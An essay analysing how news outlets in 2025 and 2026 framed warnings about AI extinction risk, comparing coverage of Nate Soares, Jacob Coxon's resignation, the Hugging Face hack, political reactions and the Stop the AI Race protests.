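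Two NPR stories a year apart suggest a change in who is described as worried about AI, from "doomers" to the people building it. The first, Michigan Public's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025), appeared in September 2025, and its title uses the language of a doomsday preacher. The second, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), came after the Hugging Face hack and Jacob Coxon's resignation.

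The stories were about different people, though, which may explain much of the contrast. The first featured Nate Soares, an outsider to the industry, and the second began with Coxon, an insider. NPR may have given insiders more respect.

Descriptions of expert opinion also changed. After the attack on Altman's home, the Washington Post wrote in its story on influencers that most experts saw "no scientific support" for claims of imminent danger to humanity. The story does not mention the Hugging Face hack. In September NPR wrote that many AI researchers, though not all, shared Coxon's concerns or some version of them. Both statements can be true, since a researcher may worry about losing control of AI without thinking that extinction is imminent. But only the Post's description gives the impression that believers are on the fringe.

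According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people outside the laboratories had begun to hear the warnings "as a safety alarm". Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Fortune, 2026) compared Coxon's resignation posts, which had more than 100 million views, with Jan Leike's post of May 2024 (6.1 million) and Mrinank Sharma's of February 2026 (about 1 million), which made almost the same argument. Lichtenberg's explanations were that anger over data centres had prepared the audience and that a claim begins to seem more plausible once people keep hearing it. Either could happen whether a warning was true or false, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

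The Hugging Face hack is better evidence and the main support for seeing the protesters as prophets, though it confirmed only part of what they had warned about. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall (2026) reports that some security experts thought the recorded incidents called for tighter oversight rather than panic. Scientific American illustrated the article with a photograph of people holding a Stop the AI Race banner, which linked the protesters to insiders' fears.

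Fortune kept the word "doomer" in Lichtenberg's headline. On the same day, Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had not explained what people should do. Among conservative outlets, RedState's *The Chilling Threat for Humanity Quietly Spreading Inside Silicon Valley’s AI Labs* (2026) repeated Coxon's warning with comparisons to *Jurassic Park* and *The Terminator*, while The Daily Wire called the reaction hysteria.

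Politicians split too, and not along party lines. Within about two days of Coxon's posts, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", which put him closer to Bernie Sanders than to President Trump, who rejected a slowdown and pushed for a faster pace. Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six came through the room to ask questions such as how much time was left.

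Some of this attention helped the protesters. In mid-November the French news agency AFP covered a rally of about 150 people outside OpenAI's headquarters, and Enikos carried the report in Greek as *«Stop The AI Race»*. The protesters wanted Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. AFP reported that demand and the reasons for it without calling anyone a doomer. Katia Bravo, a Berkeley student at the rally, admitted that people might hear the movement only as a whisper.

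Coverage of robotaxis has not changed in a comparable way. Headlines about the man who threw eggs at Waymos in Denver called him a "vigilante", which implies he had a cause, although his motive is unknown.
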